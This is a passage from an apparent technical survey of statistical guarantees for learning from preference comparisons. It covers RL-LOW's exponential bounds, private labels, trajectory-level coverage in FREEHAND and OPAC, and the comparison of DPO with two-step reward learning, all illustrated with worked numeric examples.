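where C depends only on R. The proof starts from the win rates. Clipping keeps them away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds change too steeply, so each gⱼ has tails at least as thin as those of a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to 1/(nNⱼ). The weighted sum then has a variance of at most a constant times q/n. For a suboptimal action to look best, the estimate must be wrong by at least the gap, and the probability of this is at most exp(−constant × n·gap²/q). Adding up these probabilities over all the suboptimal actions leaves the one with the largest ratio q/gap² as the dominant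 term.

Estimated log-odds are slightly biased because the logarithm is curved. The proof requires n to be large partly to keep this bias below half the gap. Its estimate of the bias is very conservative, so in the three-action example with R = 1, the proof's steps give a threshold of about 390 billion comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the actual bias in C's log-odds is about 0.009, which is small compared with the gap of 0.2.

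The constant C is loose for similar reasons. The proof makes C at least several million when R = 1, and raising R to 2 multiplies it by about 1,900. In the normal approximation behind the first table, C is about 9. The theorem, like the bounds on the estimation error, is therefore not useful for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

The same algorithm also has a worst-case guarantee proportional to 1/√n at every n. Converting the high-probability bound of Zhu and colleagues into a bound on the expected loss gives √(log n / n), so Chen and Tan remove a factor of √(log n). But their bound adds a term for every suboptimal action, which depends on how well the log connects that action to the best one. The bound of Zhu and colleagues depends only on how well the log covers the best policy relative to the reference, so it can be much smaller when the log covers some bad action poorly.

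### The lower bound

To show that the exponent can't be much better, Chen and Tan pair each problem with a second one that differs only in its reward weights and in which the hardest suboptimal action is best. Of the weight changes that would reverse the gap, they choose the one that affects the logged comparisons least.

In the three-action example, this change moves the weights from (1.0, 0.8) to (0.96, 1.16), which makes C better than A by 0.2. Most of the change falls on C's weight, because the log contains few comparisons that would reveal it. A's chance of beating B drops from 73.1% to 72.3%, and C's chance rises from 69.0% to 76.1%.

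A standard inequality then shows that, for any method, the probabilities of choosing the wrong action in the two problems add up to at least ½exp(−n/680), or about 12% for a log of 1,000 comparisons. The normal approximation for RL-LOW has an exponent of about n/2,600 on the original problem, roughly a quarter of the n/680 in this bound.

The general theorem states that every method's expected losses on the two problems add up to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)) when n is large enough, where C′ is another constant that depends on R. It covers problems in which one suboptimal action is much harder to rule out than all the others. The paper requires that action's ratio q/gap² to be at least 4 times that of any other suboptimal action, but the proof needs a factor of 16. The example satisfies both conditions, since its ratios are 278 and 1.1.

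Adding the earlier state with actions D and E would disqualify the problem, because their feature difference is also (1, −1) and so they have the same ratio as A and C. The enlarged problem is no easier, which suggests that the restriction comes from the method of proof. Chen and Tan note that the class contains problems of every hardness, so no method can achieve an exponent of n/H^(1−ε) on all problems, for any ε > 0.

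This optimality is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' result that no rule comes close to the best achievable loss on every problem, because the two results use different standards. Chen and Tan compare exponents up to a constant, so they count losses of exp(−n/1,000) and exp(−n/2,000) as equally good, even though their ratio grows without limit.

### Where the conditions are restrictive

"Sufficiently large n" means that the log has enough labels for each pair that the pair's win rate is close to its true value. Logs of chatbot responses rarely contain the same pair twice. If a pair is compared only once, its win rate is 0 or 1, and clipping sets its log-odds to −2R or 2R. With R = 2 and a true difference of 1, these values average 1.85. Collecting more pairs that are each compared once doesn't remove this bias. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem because it uses individual labels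 instead of win rates.

Chen and Tan also assume a finite set of states and a single best action in each. If states vary continuously, some usually lie so close to the boundary between two actions that the gap is nearly zero, and H is infinite. Two exactly tied best actions would also make H infinite, although choosing either loses no reward.

Even with finitely many states, H can overstate the difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. Suppose one state in a million has a gap of 0.001 and a proxy of 11.1. That state raises H to 11 million, but choosing wrongly there adds only a billionth to the expected loss. The theorem's exponent describes the very end of the learning curve, when that state is the only remaining source of error.

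Kang's exponential bound holds for every n, but it multiplies the exponential by the number of reward functions needed to approximate all the permitted ones. It also requires every permitted reward function to have a clear best action, whereas RL-LOW requires this only of the true reward function.

### Why this doesn't contradict the failure of the greedy policy

In the four-action log on which the greedy policy fails at every length, only one comparison links a₂ with a₃, so its share is 1/n. RL-LOW is no better protected there than the greedy policy. To compare a₁ with the best action, a₄, RL-LOW must put full weight on that one comparison, so the proxy is n. The gap is 1.0, so the ratio for this pair is also n, and it is the largest ratio when n is above about 100. H then equals n, so n/H stays at 1 and the upper bound does not fall as n grows.

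If the share stayed at 1%, H would be about 101 for a log of any length. For a log of 10,000, n/H would then be about 99, and the bound would fall exponentially as the log grew.

The two papers also measure success differently. Zhu's guarantee for pessimism holds with probability at least 1 − η and doesn't limit the loss in the remaining cases. Chen and Tan bound the expected loss, which includes those cases. They explain that getting an exponentially small expected loss from Zhu's theorem would require setting η to about exp(−n/H), which the learner can't do because H depends on the unknown gaps. If it guessed too small an η, the confidence set would stop shrinking and could remain too wide to identify the best action.

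This limitation comes from how that theorem derives its bound, and pessimism can still be fast on a fixed problem. With η fixed, the penalty shrinks as 1/√n and eventually becomes small compared with the gaps. After that, the pessimistic policy errs only if the estimates are off by a substantial part of a gap, which has an exponentially small probability when the log's proportions are fixed. The same reasoning applies to the greedy policy based on maximum likelihood. RL-LOW adds an explicit exponent and a proof that the exponent's dependence on H is the right one.

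### Keeping the labels private

A person's preference between two answers to a political question may reveal their politics. Chen and Tan therefore adapt RL-LOW to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on one person's data. In their version, changing any single label can raise the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. This protects the labels but not the states and pairs.

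The private algorithm adds normally distributed noise to each win rate before clipping it. If the log contains m comparisons of a pair, the noise has standard deviation

√(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (εm)

The noise can be this small because changing one label moves the win rate by only 1/m. The sampling error in the win rate is proportional to 1/√m, so the added noise becomes much smaller than the sampling error as m grows.

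With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in the win rate of C against B has a standard deviation of 0.097 in a log of 100 comparisons, while the sampling error is 0.046. The private algorithm would choose C in about 35% of such logs, compared with 19% without the noise. In a log 100 times as long, the noise would add about 4% to the variance of the win rate.

Chen and Tan's bound for the private algorithm has the exponent

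C″ · min( n/H, (n/H_DP)² )

where C″ is a constant and H_DP grows as the privacy requirement tightens. (The printed definition of H_DP divides by √ε, but the proof gives ε.) The second term grows as n², so it overtakes the first once n exceeds H_DP²/H. The exponent is then the same as without privacy, up to a constant, and they conclude that privacy comes "for free" in large datasets.

Privacy does not change the exponential rate at which the probability of choosing the wrong action falls, but it can increase that probability by a constant factor. Under the normal approximation in the three-action example, the private algorithm chooses the wrong action four or five times as often as the ordinary one, however long the log gets. The privacy definition also protects one label at a time, so someone who contributed hundreds of labels would have weaker protection.

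Chen and Tan credit Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) with an earlier bound, of order 1/√n, on the error in privately estimated rewards. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves a worst-case lower bound for private labels when the objective also penalises departures from a reference policy.

### Comparison with scores

Scores lead to the same kind of exponent. If labelers had scored A 900 times and C 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, linear regression would estimate the difference with a variance of 11.1/n, which equals the proxy divided by n. The variance from comparisons is about 52/n. The regression would rank C above A in about 3% of logs of this length, instead of 19%. More precise scores would widen this advantage and noisy enough scores would reverse it, but neither would change H.

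A learner that can choose which action to score next has an easier task. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a strategy for choosing among K unrelated actions. Its expected loss is about exp(−cn/(H′ log K)), where c is a constant and H′ is the sum of 1/gap² over the suboptimal actions. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. H′ does not depend on coverage, because the learner can collect more scores wherever it needs them. In the three-action example, H′ would be only 26.

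For fixed logs of scores, most work on gaps concerns tasks with many steps. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves faster rates under particular conditions on how the log covers good policies, with nearly matching lower bounds. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves a bound proportional to 1/n divided by the smallest gap, which shrinks faster than 1/√n but much more slowly than an exponential bound. Under stronger conditions, it also proves that the loss is exactly zero once the log is long enough. This is similar to Chen and Tan's result for comparisons, because an exponentially small expected loss means that the learner almost always finds the policy that picks the best action in every state, which has zero loss.

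## Proofs about tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, each action earns a reward and also affects which state comes next, so an action with a low reward can be right because of where it leads. The learner wants a policy with a high expected total reward over H steps, and its suboptimality is the shortfall from the best possible expected total. (H is the usual letter for the number of steps and is unrelated to Chen and Tan's hardness.)

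Joining two earlier examples gives a task with two steps. The learner starts in the state with actions A, B and C, whose rewards are 1.0, 0 and 0.8. Choosing A or C keeps it in that state for the second step. Choosing B takes it to the other state, where D earns 2.8 and E earns 2.6. Although B has the lowest immediate reward, the best plan is B followed by D, which earns 2.8 in total, compared with 2.0 for taking A twice.

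### Three kinds of comparison

A labeler who compares A with B at the first step could be answering any of three questions, and the answers differ:

| What the labeler compares | Side with A | Side with B | Chance that B's side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | 1.0 | 0 | 27% |
| Long-run values | 2.0 | 2.8 | 69% |
| The trajectories A, A and B, E | 2.0 | 2.6 | 65% |

The long-run value Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A trajectory comparison instead depends on what happened after the action, including any mistakes.

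All three kinds lead to a logistic regression, but with different inputs or different weights. For immediate rewards, the input is the feature difference φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′), as before. For trajectories, Zhu and colleagues add up the features along each one:

δ = Σₕ φ(sₕ,aₕ) − Σₕ φ(s′ₕ,a′ₕ)

In the example, the trajectory A, A has total features (2, 0), and the trajectory B, D has (2, 1). Comparing the two therefore measures the second weight directly and gives no information about the first.

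For long-run values, the linear version assumes that Q* is a weighted sum of the features. The input is still φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′), but the weights describe Q* instead of the reward. At the first step of the example, the weights (−0.8, −1.0) reproduce the differences in long-run value between A, B and C. Both weights are negative even though both features raise the immediate reward.

For trajectory comparisons, Zhu and colleagues obtain the same rates for the estimation error and the pessimistic policy's loss as for a single decision, where n is now the number of trajectory pairs. The number of steps affects the constant through the slope of the logistic function. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, and the slope at 10 is about 1/22,000.

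### An unknown constant in each state

Comparisons of immediate rewards determine the reward in each state s only up to a constant c(s). In a single decision, this constant doesn't affect how policies rank, because the policy doesn't influence the state. In a task with many steps, the constants shift a policy's expected total reward by Σₕ E[c(sₕ)], which depends on the states the policy visits.

The multi-step version of Chen and Tan's RL-LOW has this problem. It picks a fixed action in every state, subtracts that action's estimated reward from those of the other actions, and plans with the differences as if they were rewards. Suppose the fixed actions in the example are B and E. The differences are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D. Taking A twice appears to earn 2.0, while taking B and then D appears to earn 0.2. The planner therefore takes A twice and loses 0.8, even with unlimited labels.

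Choosing other fixed actions doesn't correct the ranking. Subtracting the rewards of f₁ in the first state and f₂ in the second changes the apparent advantage of plan A, A over plan B, D from −0.8 to −0.8 + r(f₂) − r(f₁). Since r(f₂) is at least 2.6 and r(f₁) is at most 1.0, the wrong plan always looks better by at least 0.8.

The method is sound if the fixed action earns the same reward in every state, as a "do nothing" action with all-zero features would. Subtracting its reward then changes every H-step total by the same amount. Without this or a similar condition, the method can converge to the wrong plan as the log grows.

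The linear model can also supply the missing levels. In the example, comparisons of A with B and of C with B determine both weights, and therefore that D earns 2.8 more than B, although nobody compared D with B. RL-LOW could therefore measure every reward in both states relative to B's. With the estimates from the 1,000-comparison log, (1.00, 1.10), the planner would take B and then E, and lose only 0.2.

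This repair requires a stronger condition on the log than Chen and Tan's span condition, which concerns only pairs of actions in the same state. The difference between D's features and B's must also lie in the span of the logged differences. If D and E shared a feature that was zero everywhere else, no log of comparisons within states could determine its weight.

Comparing whole trajectories avoids the problem because each trajectory's total reward includes the reward levels of the states it passes through. If the compared trajectories start in the same state, one constant remains undetermined for each starting state. This is harmless when all trajectories have the same length, because the policy doesn't affect the starting state.

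### Comparing long-run values

Comparisons of long-run value are also unaffected by constants, but for a different reason. The labeler has, in effect, already done the planning, so the learner only has to find the action with the highest Q* in each state.

Pessimism is hard to apply to such a log, however. To find a policy's pessimistic value, the learner must work out what the policy would earn under each set of weights that fits the labels. Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the current action, which may differ from what the policy does. The two are related by

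J(π) = J(π*) − Σₕ E_π[ max_b Q*(sₕ,b) − Q*(sₕ,π(sₕ)) ]

where J is the expected total reward and the expectation is over the states that π visits. The maximum covers every action in those states, including actions that no labeler ever saw. With a single decision, the maximum cancels when the learner compares π with a reference policy, because both face the same states. With many steps they may visit different states, so it doesn't cancel.

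An extra action F in the second state shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the log compares A, B and C with each other and D with E, all as often as anyone could want, but never includes F. Each action has its own feature, so labels on one action reveal nothing about another. Two problems then produce the same labels:

| | Reward of D | Reward of E | Reward of F | Total from B, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
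| First problem | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Second problem | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

B has a long-run value of 2.8 in both problems, so labelers prefer it to A equally often. In the first problem, the best policy is B followed by D, and the log covers both actions. Yet no method can determine whether to follow B with D or with F. The cautious choice, taking A twice, loses 0.8 in both problems. Covering the best policy's actions is therefore not enough for this kind of comparison, whatever the algorithm.

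Zhan and colleagues don't use pessimism here and require broader coverage. Their method, FREEHAND-action, fits the differences in Q* at each step by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest estimate. Coverage is sufficient if the log covers the states the best policy visits, one side of the logged pairs covers that policy's actions, and the other side covers every action in those states. The log doesn't have to cover states the best policy never reaches. Zhan and colleagues contrast this with the stricter requirement in Zhu's analysis.

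They also need a margin condition, which limits how often the best policy visits states where another action is almost as good. For every action, step and α > 0,

P(0 < gap < α) ≤ (α/α₀)^β

where the gap is now the difference in Q* between the best action and the other one, and α₀ and β are constants. A larger β means fewer close calls, and β = ∞ means that every nonzero gap is at least α₀. The bound on the loss is proportional to n^(−β/(β+2)). This is n^(−1/3) for β = 1, 1/√n for β = 2 and 1/n for β = ∞.

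The last rate holds because, if the average squared error is of order 1/n, the error can exceed a fixed gap in only about a 1/n share of the states. For a single decision with finitely many states, RL-LOW's guarantee is exponential, so 1/n is not the best possible rate on every problem with a fixed gap.

Comparing long-run values can also avoid the exponential growth of the factor 1/slope with the reward range. The relevant range is then the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the learner acts optimally afterwards. In a 100-step task with rewards up to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories may differ by 100, but if the learner can recover from any mistake within two steps, a mistake loses at most about 2. The factor 1/slope is then 9.5 instead of roughly e¹⁰⁰. This requires labelers to judge actions by what would follow under optimal play, which is much harder than judging an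 immediate result.

### FREEHAND and its coverage coefficient

Zhan and colleagues' main algorithm, FREEHAND, learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. The reward can be any function of the trajectory from a chosen class, such as linear functions or neural networks, and need not be a sum over steps. The algorithm assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and has three steps:

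1. Fit the reward function by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum.
3. For each policy, find its lowest expected reward under any of the remaining functions, relative to the average reward of a reference distribution of trajectories. Return the policy for which this value is highest.

The third step extends pessimism from a single decision to a sequence of decisions. Because the reward may depend on the whole trajectory, the search includes policies that depend on earlier states and actions.

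The guarantee compares the returned policy with any target policy, which may be the best one. With probability at least 1 − η, the loss relative to the target is at most

C κ √( c (log 𝒩 + log(1/η)) / n )

where c is an unspecified constant, κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link over the reward range, and 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 is about d, apart from logarithmic factors.

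The coefficient C measures coverage. For each candidate reward function, consider its error in estimating the difference in reward between two trajectories. The coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(average error between target and reference) / (root-mean-square error on logged pairs)

or zero if this is negative. C is large if some reward function is nearly right about the logged pairs but badly wrong about the target.

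With linear rewards and Σ built from the trajectory differences δ, C is essentially at most ‖φ̄(π) − φ̄(ref)‖_Σ⁻¹, where φ̄ is the expected total feature vector. This is the coverage factor in Zhu's bound with v set to the reference's average features. If the reference is (A, A), a log that only compares (A, A) with (B, D) has a coefficient of at most 1 for the target (B, D), so it covers the best policy well even though it gives no information about the first weight.

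If the target is the reference, C is zero, and so is the reference's pessimistic value. The algorithm can therefore always choose a policy whose pessimistic value is at least zero. If the reference is the policy that generated one side of the logged pairs, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that policy. In practice the learner estimates the reference's average reward from the log, which adds an error of order 1/√n.

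When the transitions are unknown, Zhan and colleagues build a second confidence set from the logged state changes and take the worst case over both sets. This adds a term to the bound for the error in the transitions, multiplied by H and by the reward range. Because the search in the third step is computationally hard, they describe an approximate version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty and alternates between gradient steps for the policy and the reward.

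### Why covering each step may not be enough

For an unrestricted reward class, C can be as large as the square root of

max over τ of P_target(τ) / P_log(τ)

where τ ranges over whole trajectories. This ratio can be enormous. If the logging policy takes the target's action with probability 1/2 at each step, the ratio is 2ᴴ, or about a million for 20 steps. The corresponding ratio for a single step is only 2.

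Theory for logs with a reward at every step usually relies on the single-step ratio. Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues shows that with one comparison per pair of trajectories, a small single-step ratio isn't enough, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Their example has one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and only the last two steps earn anything. The log contains two kinds of trajectory in equal numbers:

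| Last two actions | Total if a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns 0 | Total if a₂ earns 1 and a₁ earns 0 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| a₂, a₁ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| a₁, a₁ | 2 | 0 | No |
| a₂, a₂ | 0 | 2 | No |

Each action makes up half of the log at each of these steps, so the single-step ratio is 2. But every logged trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both reward functions, so in every comparison the two trajectories are equally likely to be preferred. Any policy's losses on the two problems add up to 2, so its loss is at least 1 on one of them, however long the log is.

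Scoring each trajectory wouldn't help, since all the scores would also average 1. A score for each step would reveal the better action almost immediately. The difficulty therefore comes from labeling whole trajectories instead of individual steps, whether the labels are scores or comparisons.

Their Theorem 3 shows that the loss must grow with the trajectory ratio, roughly as √(ratio/n) when the ratio is large and n is larger still. This nearly matches FREEHAND's guarantee. The proof uses a log with only two trajectories, one repeating a₁ and the other repeating a₂, and a reward that depends on the trajectory as a whole, so the problem reduces to a single choice between two options. It doesn't settle whether the loss must be that large at a ratio of 2ᴴ when the reward is a sum of per-step rewards and the log contains more varied trajectories.

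### The cost of one score per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026) study that case in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They start with a setting where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the log contains only one noisy score per trajectory. The score lies between 0 and H, and its expected value is the trajectory's true total reward.

OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic) starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, it first finds a reward function and a matching estimate of long-run values that rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the logged actions. It penalises reward functions that fit the trajectory scores badly and value estimates that are inconsistent from one time step to the next. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. At the end, it returns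 a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

If the function classes are rich enough and there are enough rounds, OPAC's loss is at most of order

H² √(C_step / n)

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of trajectories and C_step is the single-step ratio for the best policy. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid the factor H² when C_step is at most 2. To come within ε of the best total, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case. The lower bound that Ren and Xie cite for logs with a reward at every step is H³/ε². One score per trajectory thus costs an extra factor of H in trajectories, or √H in suboptimality.

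The lower bound comes from a chain with one state at each step and two actions, one of which is better by a small gap. The log chooses between them at random. There are no transitions to learn, so Ren and Xie attribute the extra cost entirely to compressing H rewards into one label. But the score in their example is also extremely noisy, because it is always either 0 or H. A large-sample calculation on the same chain separates the two effects:

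| Label | Standard error of one step's estimated gap |
|---|---|
| A score of 0 or 1 at every step | 1/√n |
| The sum of those scores | √(H/n) |
| A single score of 0 or H | H/√n |
| A Bradley-Terry comparison of two trajectories | 2.8/√n |

The worst-case loss on the chain is roughly H times the standard error, multiplied by a constant. Adding up the step scores raises it by √H, because the noise from all the other steps obscures each step's contribution. The all-or-nothing score raises it by another √H. Labelling only at the end is thus expensive on this chain even with the best available total, but half of the increase in the exponent comes from the type of score. (The ratio between the first and third rows is H, larger than the √H between the two worst cases, because the worst problem for step-by-step rewards is a different one.)

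The last row assumes small gaps and n pairs of trajectories. Bradley-Terry noise doesn't grow with trajectory length, so with more than about three steps, a comparison is more informative here than a score of 0 or H. Ren and Xie's lower bound applies only to scores, and this chain would not extend it to such comparisons.

### Trajectory comparisons and the two coverage results

Ren and Xie adapt OPAC to comparisons by replacing the squared error on the scores with the logistic loss on the pairs. Their bound keeps the leading term H²√(C_step/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 2, in which a single-step ratio of 2 did not help.

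The explanation is that the two papers generate trajectories differently. Ren and Xie draw both trajectories of a pair independently from one Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. In Zhan's example, the last two actions are perfectly correlated. No Markov policy could produce that log, because the state is always the same and so the last action can't depend on the one before it.

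A Markov policy with the same 50:50 choice at each step would produce a₁, a₁ in a quarter of trajectories and a₂, a₂ in another quarter. Five eighths of the comparisons would then be between trajectories with different total rewards, and a modest number of comparisons would be enough to identify the better action.

Ren and Xie's proof depends on this through a lemma about sums. Let g(s,a) be the error in the estimated reward of each step. If the log comes from a Markov policy, then for any target policy π,

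( E_π[Σₕ g(sₕ,aₕ)] )² ≤ H · C_step · E_log[ (Σₕ g(sₕ,aₕ))² ]

A small error in the logged totals therefore implies a small error in π's total. In Zhan's example, the difference g between the two reward functions sums to zero on every logged trajectory and to 2 on a₁, a₁, which is not in the log, so the right side is zero and the left side is 4. With a Markov log, every way of reaching a state occurs with every way of continuing from it, so errors at different steps cannot cancel throughout the log yet fail to cancel under π.

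The two analyses also differ in what else they assume:

| | FREEHAND | OPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in a pair | Independent, from two arbitrary distributions | Independent, from one Markov policy |
| Reward | Any function of the trajectory in the class | Sum of step rewards |
| Transitions | Known, or from a class of models | Unknown |
| Value estimates | Not needed | Class must contain close fits to all one-step updates |
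| Coverage, at worst | Whole trajectories | Single steps |

Drawing both trajectories from the same policy matters less than the policy being Markov. When the two trajectories are drawn independently from different policies, the mean squared error in the difference is at least the variance of the error for either trajectory alone. The reward-fitting part of the proof would therefore still work if only one trajectory came from a Markov policy with good coverage.

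A log that pools trajectories from several policies can easily violate the Markov condition. Pooling two policies, one that takes a₂ at the second-last step and one that takes it at the last, would produce Zhan's log. Adding the whole history to the state makes every policy Markov, but the last state and action then determine the entire trajectory, so the single-step ratio is as large as the trajectory ratio. The same is true for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and treats the text so far as its state, so the better coverage result gives it no advantage.

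The preference constants also depend on H. The main one multiplies OPAC's bound by √(1 + 1/α), where α is half the slope of the logistic function at H, the largest possible difference in totals. If a difference of 1 adds 1 to the log-odds, this factor is about 210 for 10 steps and 31,000 for 20. The claim of "the same leading order" is therefore accurate only if H is treated as fixed.

Suppose instead that labelers respond to the average reward per step, so that a difference of H in the totals adds 1 to the log-odds. The factor then grows only in proportion to H, and the leading term is of order H³/√n. Comparisons also lose their advantage on the chain, where the standard error rises from 2.8/√n to 2.8H/√n.

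A large range increases the number of comparisons more for FREEHAND than for OPAC, because FREEHAND's loss contains the full factor κ. For a range of 10, this multiplies the number of comparisons by 485 million, while OPAC's constant multiplies it by about 44,000. FREEHAND's proof first bounds the error in the win probabilities and then divides by the slope. Ren and Xie's proof uses the curvature of the likelihood directly, so their bound has a single factor of 1/slope, as in large-sample theory for one decision.

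### When the total is not a sum

The lemma applies only to rewards that are summed over steps. Some trajectories, such as mathematical proofs, are worth something only if every step is correct. Ren and Xie show that a learner that sees only whether the whole trajectory succeeded may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even when transitions are deterministic and the single-step ratio is at most 2. For trajectories of 20 steps, their bound implies an expected loss of at least 1/8 for any method with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories, where success is worth 1.

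In a chain of H steps with two possible actions at each step, one of them correct, logged actions chosen at random produce a fully correct trajectory only about once in 2ᴴ attempts. All other trajectories earn zero reward. A comparison between two of them would have a random result, so learning from comparisons would be as hard as learning from rewards. Labels for individual steps would reveal the correct actions after a few trajectories.

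Ren and Xie also identify objectives between these extremes that remain learnable. Their conditions limit the extent to which different step rewards can produce nearly the same outcome, and how much of the difference disappears when the algorithm computes values one step at a time. For sums, none of the difference disappears in that computation. For the all-success objective, the exponential lower bound means that FREEHAND's dependence on whole-trajectory coverage is unavoidable in general, even with a Markov log.

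## Proofs about methods that stay close to the logged policy

Developers who train language models rarely look for the policy with the highest estimated reward. They start from a model that already writes acceptable responses and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The starting model is called the reference policy, π_ref, and it has often generated the responses in the log as well. Policies are randomised here, so π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The objective is

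J_β(π) = E_π[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

It is zero when the policies are the same and infinite if π sometimes takes an action that π_ref never takes. A policy that always takes action a has a divergence of log(1/π_ref(a)). In the three-action example, suppose the reference policy matches the action frequencies in the log, which are 45% for A, 50% for B and 5% for C. The divergence is then 0.80 for always taking A and 3.0 for always taking C. Like pessimism, the penalty counts against C because C is rare.

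### The best penalised policy

For a given reward, the policy that maximises J_β is

π_β(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a linear reward, the logarithm of this policy is log π_ref(a|s) + ⟨θ*, φ(s,a)⟩/β, minus a constant for the state. A policy is log-linear if its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, up to such a constant. If the reference policy is log-linear with weights w_ref on the features φ, the best penalised policy is log-linear too, with weights w_ref + θ*/β.

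The learner has to use estimated rewards in this formula. The 1,000-comparison log gives 1.00 for A, 0 for B and 1.10 for C, which leads to these policies:

| β | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 77% | under 0.01% | 23% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | almost never | 99.96% | 0.20 |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to a mediocre reference policy, and a weak one reproduces the greedy policy's mistake. The intermediate value does better than either. Its policy favours A over C only because the reference policy takes A nine times as often as C. If the reference policy took all three actions equally often, C would be the most likely action at every β.

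### Fitting the policy directly

The usual procedure has two steps. The learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood and then searches for the policy that maximises J_β under that reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one. It starts by solving the formula for the best penalised policy for the reward:

r(s,a) = β log( π_β(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s)

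Every policy therefore implies a reward, up to a constant in each state. Comparisons within a state don't depend on that constant, so Z(s), which is very hard to compute for a language model, cancels. Substituting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives DPO's training loss:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log(π(wᵢ|sᵢ)/π_ref(wᵢ|sᵢ)) − β log(π(lᵢ|sᵢ)/π_ref(lᵢ|sᵢ)) )

where wᵢ is the action that won comparison i and lᵢ is the one that lost.

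For log-linear policies, minimizing the DPO loss is again a logistic regression. If the policy has weights w on the same features as the reference, the expression inside σ is ⟨β(w − w_ref), δ⟩, where δ is the winner's features minus the loser's. DPO then fits β(w − w_ref) exactly as maximum likelihood fits θ. If no limit on the size of the weights binds, DPO returns w_ref + θ̂/β, the same policy as the two-step method. The methods can differ only if the policy and the reward have different features, if limits on the weights bind, or if the log doesn't determine θ̂.

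### Reward dimension and policy dimension

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy is log-linear in d_P features, which may be different ones. (Their printed version of the DPO loss omits a factor of β in front of the reference policy's term.) They measure suboptimality in true reward, without the penalty. Leaving out coverage and constants, their bounds have these parts:

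| | Two steps | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Cost of the penalty | At most β · KL(best policy ‖ π_ref) | About the same |
| Extra error if the true reward is not linear | 2ε | The smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to β |

Here ε is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the reward.

The number of features matters most when a reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. The theorem for DPO requires policy features that can express everything the reward features can, so DPO usually has at least as many weights to learn. If the reward has two features but the policy has ten, DPO's bound is five times what it would be with two, while the two-step bound stays the same. Nika and colleagues expect a larger difference in tasks with many steps, and they extend both bounds to such tasks when transitions are deterministic.

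Nika and colleagues conclude that, when the dimensions are equal, the two-step method does better on short logs and DPO does better on long ones. The bounds cross at about n = d/β², or 10,000 comparisons for d = 100 and β = 0.1. But if the features are also the same, the two methods return the same policy, so neither can do better. Both bounds then apply to that policy, and only the smaller one matters. Nika and colleagues present each rate as the best possible, but that can't be true of both in this case.

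The two-step learner can avoid any loss from the penalty by setting the penalty strength β to zero, but DPO can't because its bound contains 1/β. The best β for DPO is proportional to √(d_P/n), which brings its estimation error back to √(d_P/n). For d_P = 2 and 1,000 comparisons, this β is about 0.045. The loss from the penalty is then at most 0.036 if the best action is A, but up to 0.13 if it is C.

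### When the true reward is not linear

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a linear reward model's approximation error, so 2ε stays in the two-step bound. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid this persistent error if β shrinks as 1/√n. Their extra term for DPO is proportional to β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_β), where π_θ is the best log-linear policy and π_β is the best penalised policy of any kind.

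This term vanishes only if the KL divergence stays bounded as β falls, which is a strong assumption. For any policy π, the following holds exactly:

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

Nika's term is therefore proportional to the penalised reward lost by using the best log-linear policy. If every log-linear policy takes a wrong action in some state, the KL divergence grows as 1/β, so β times the divergence doesn't go to zero.

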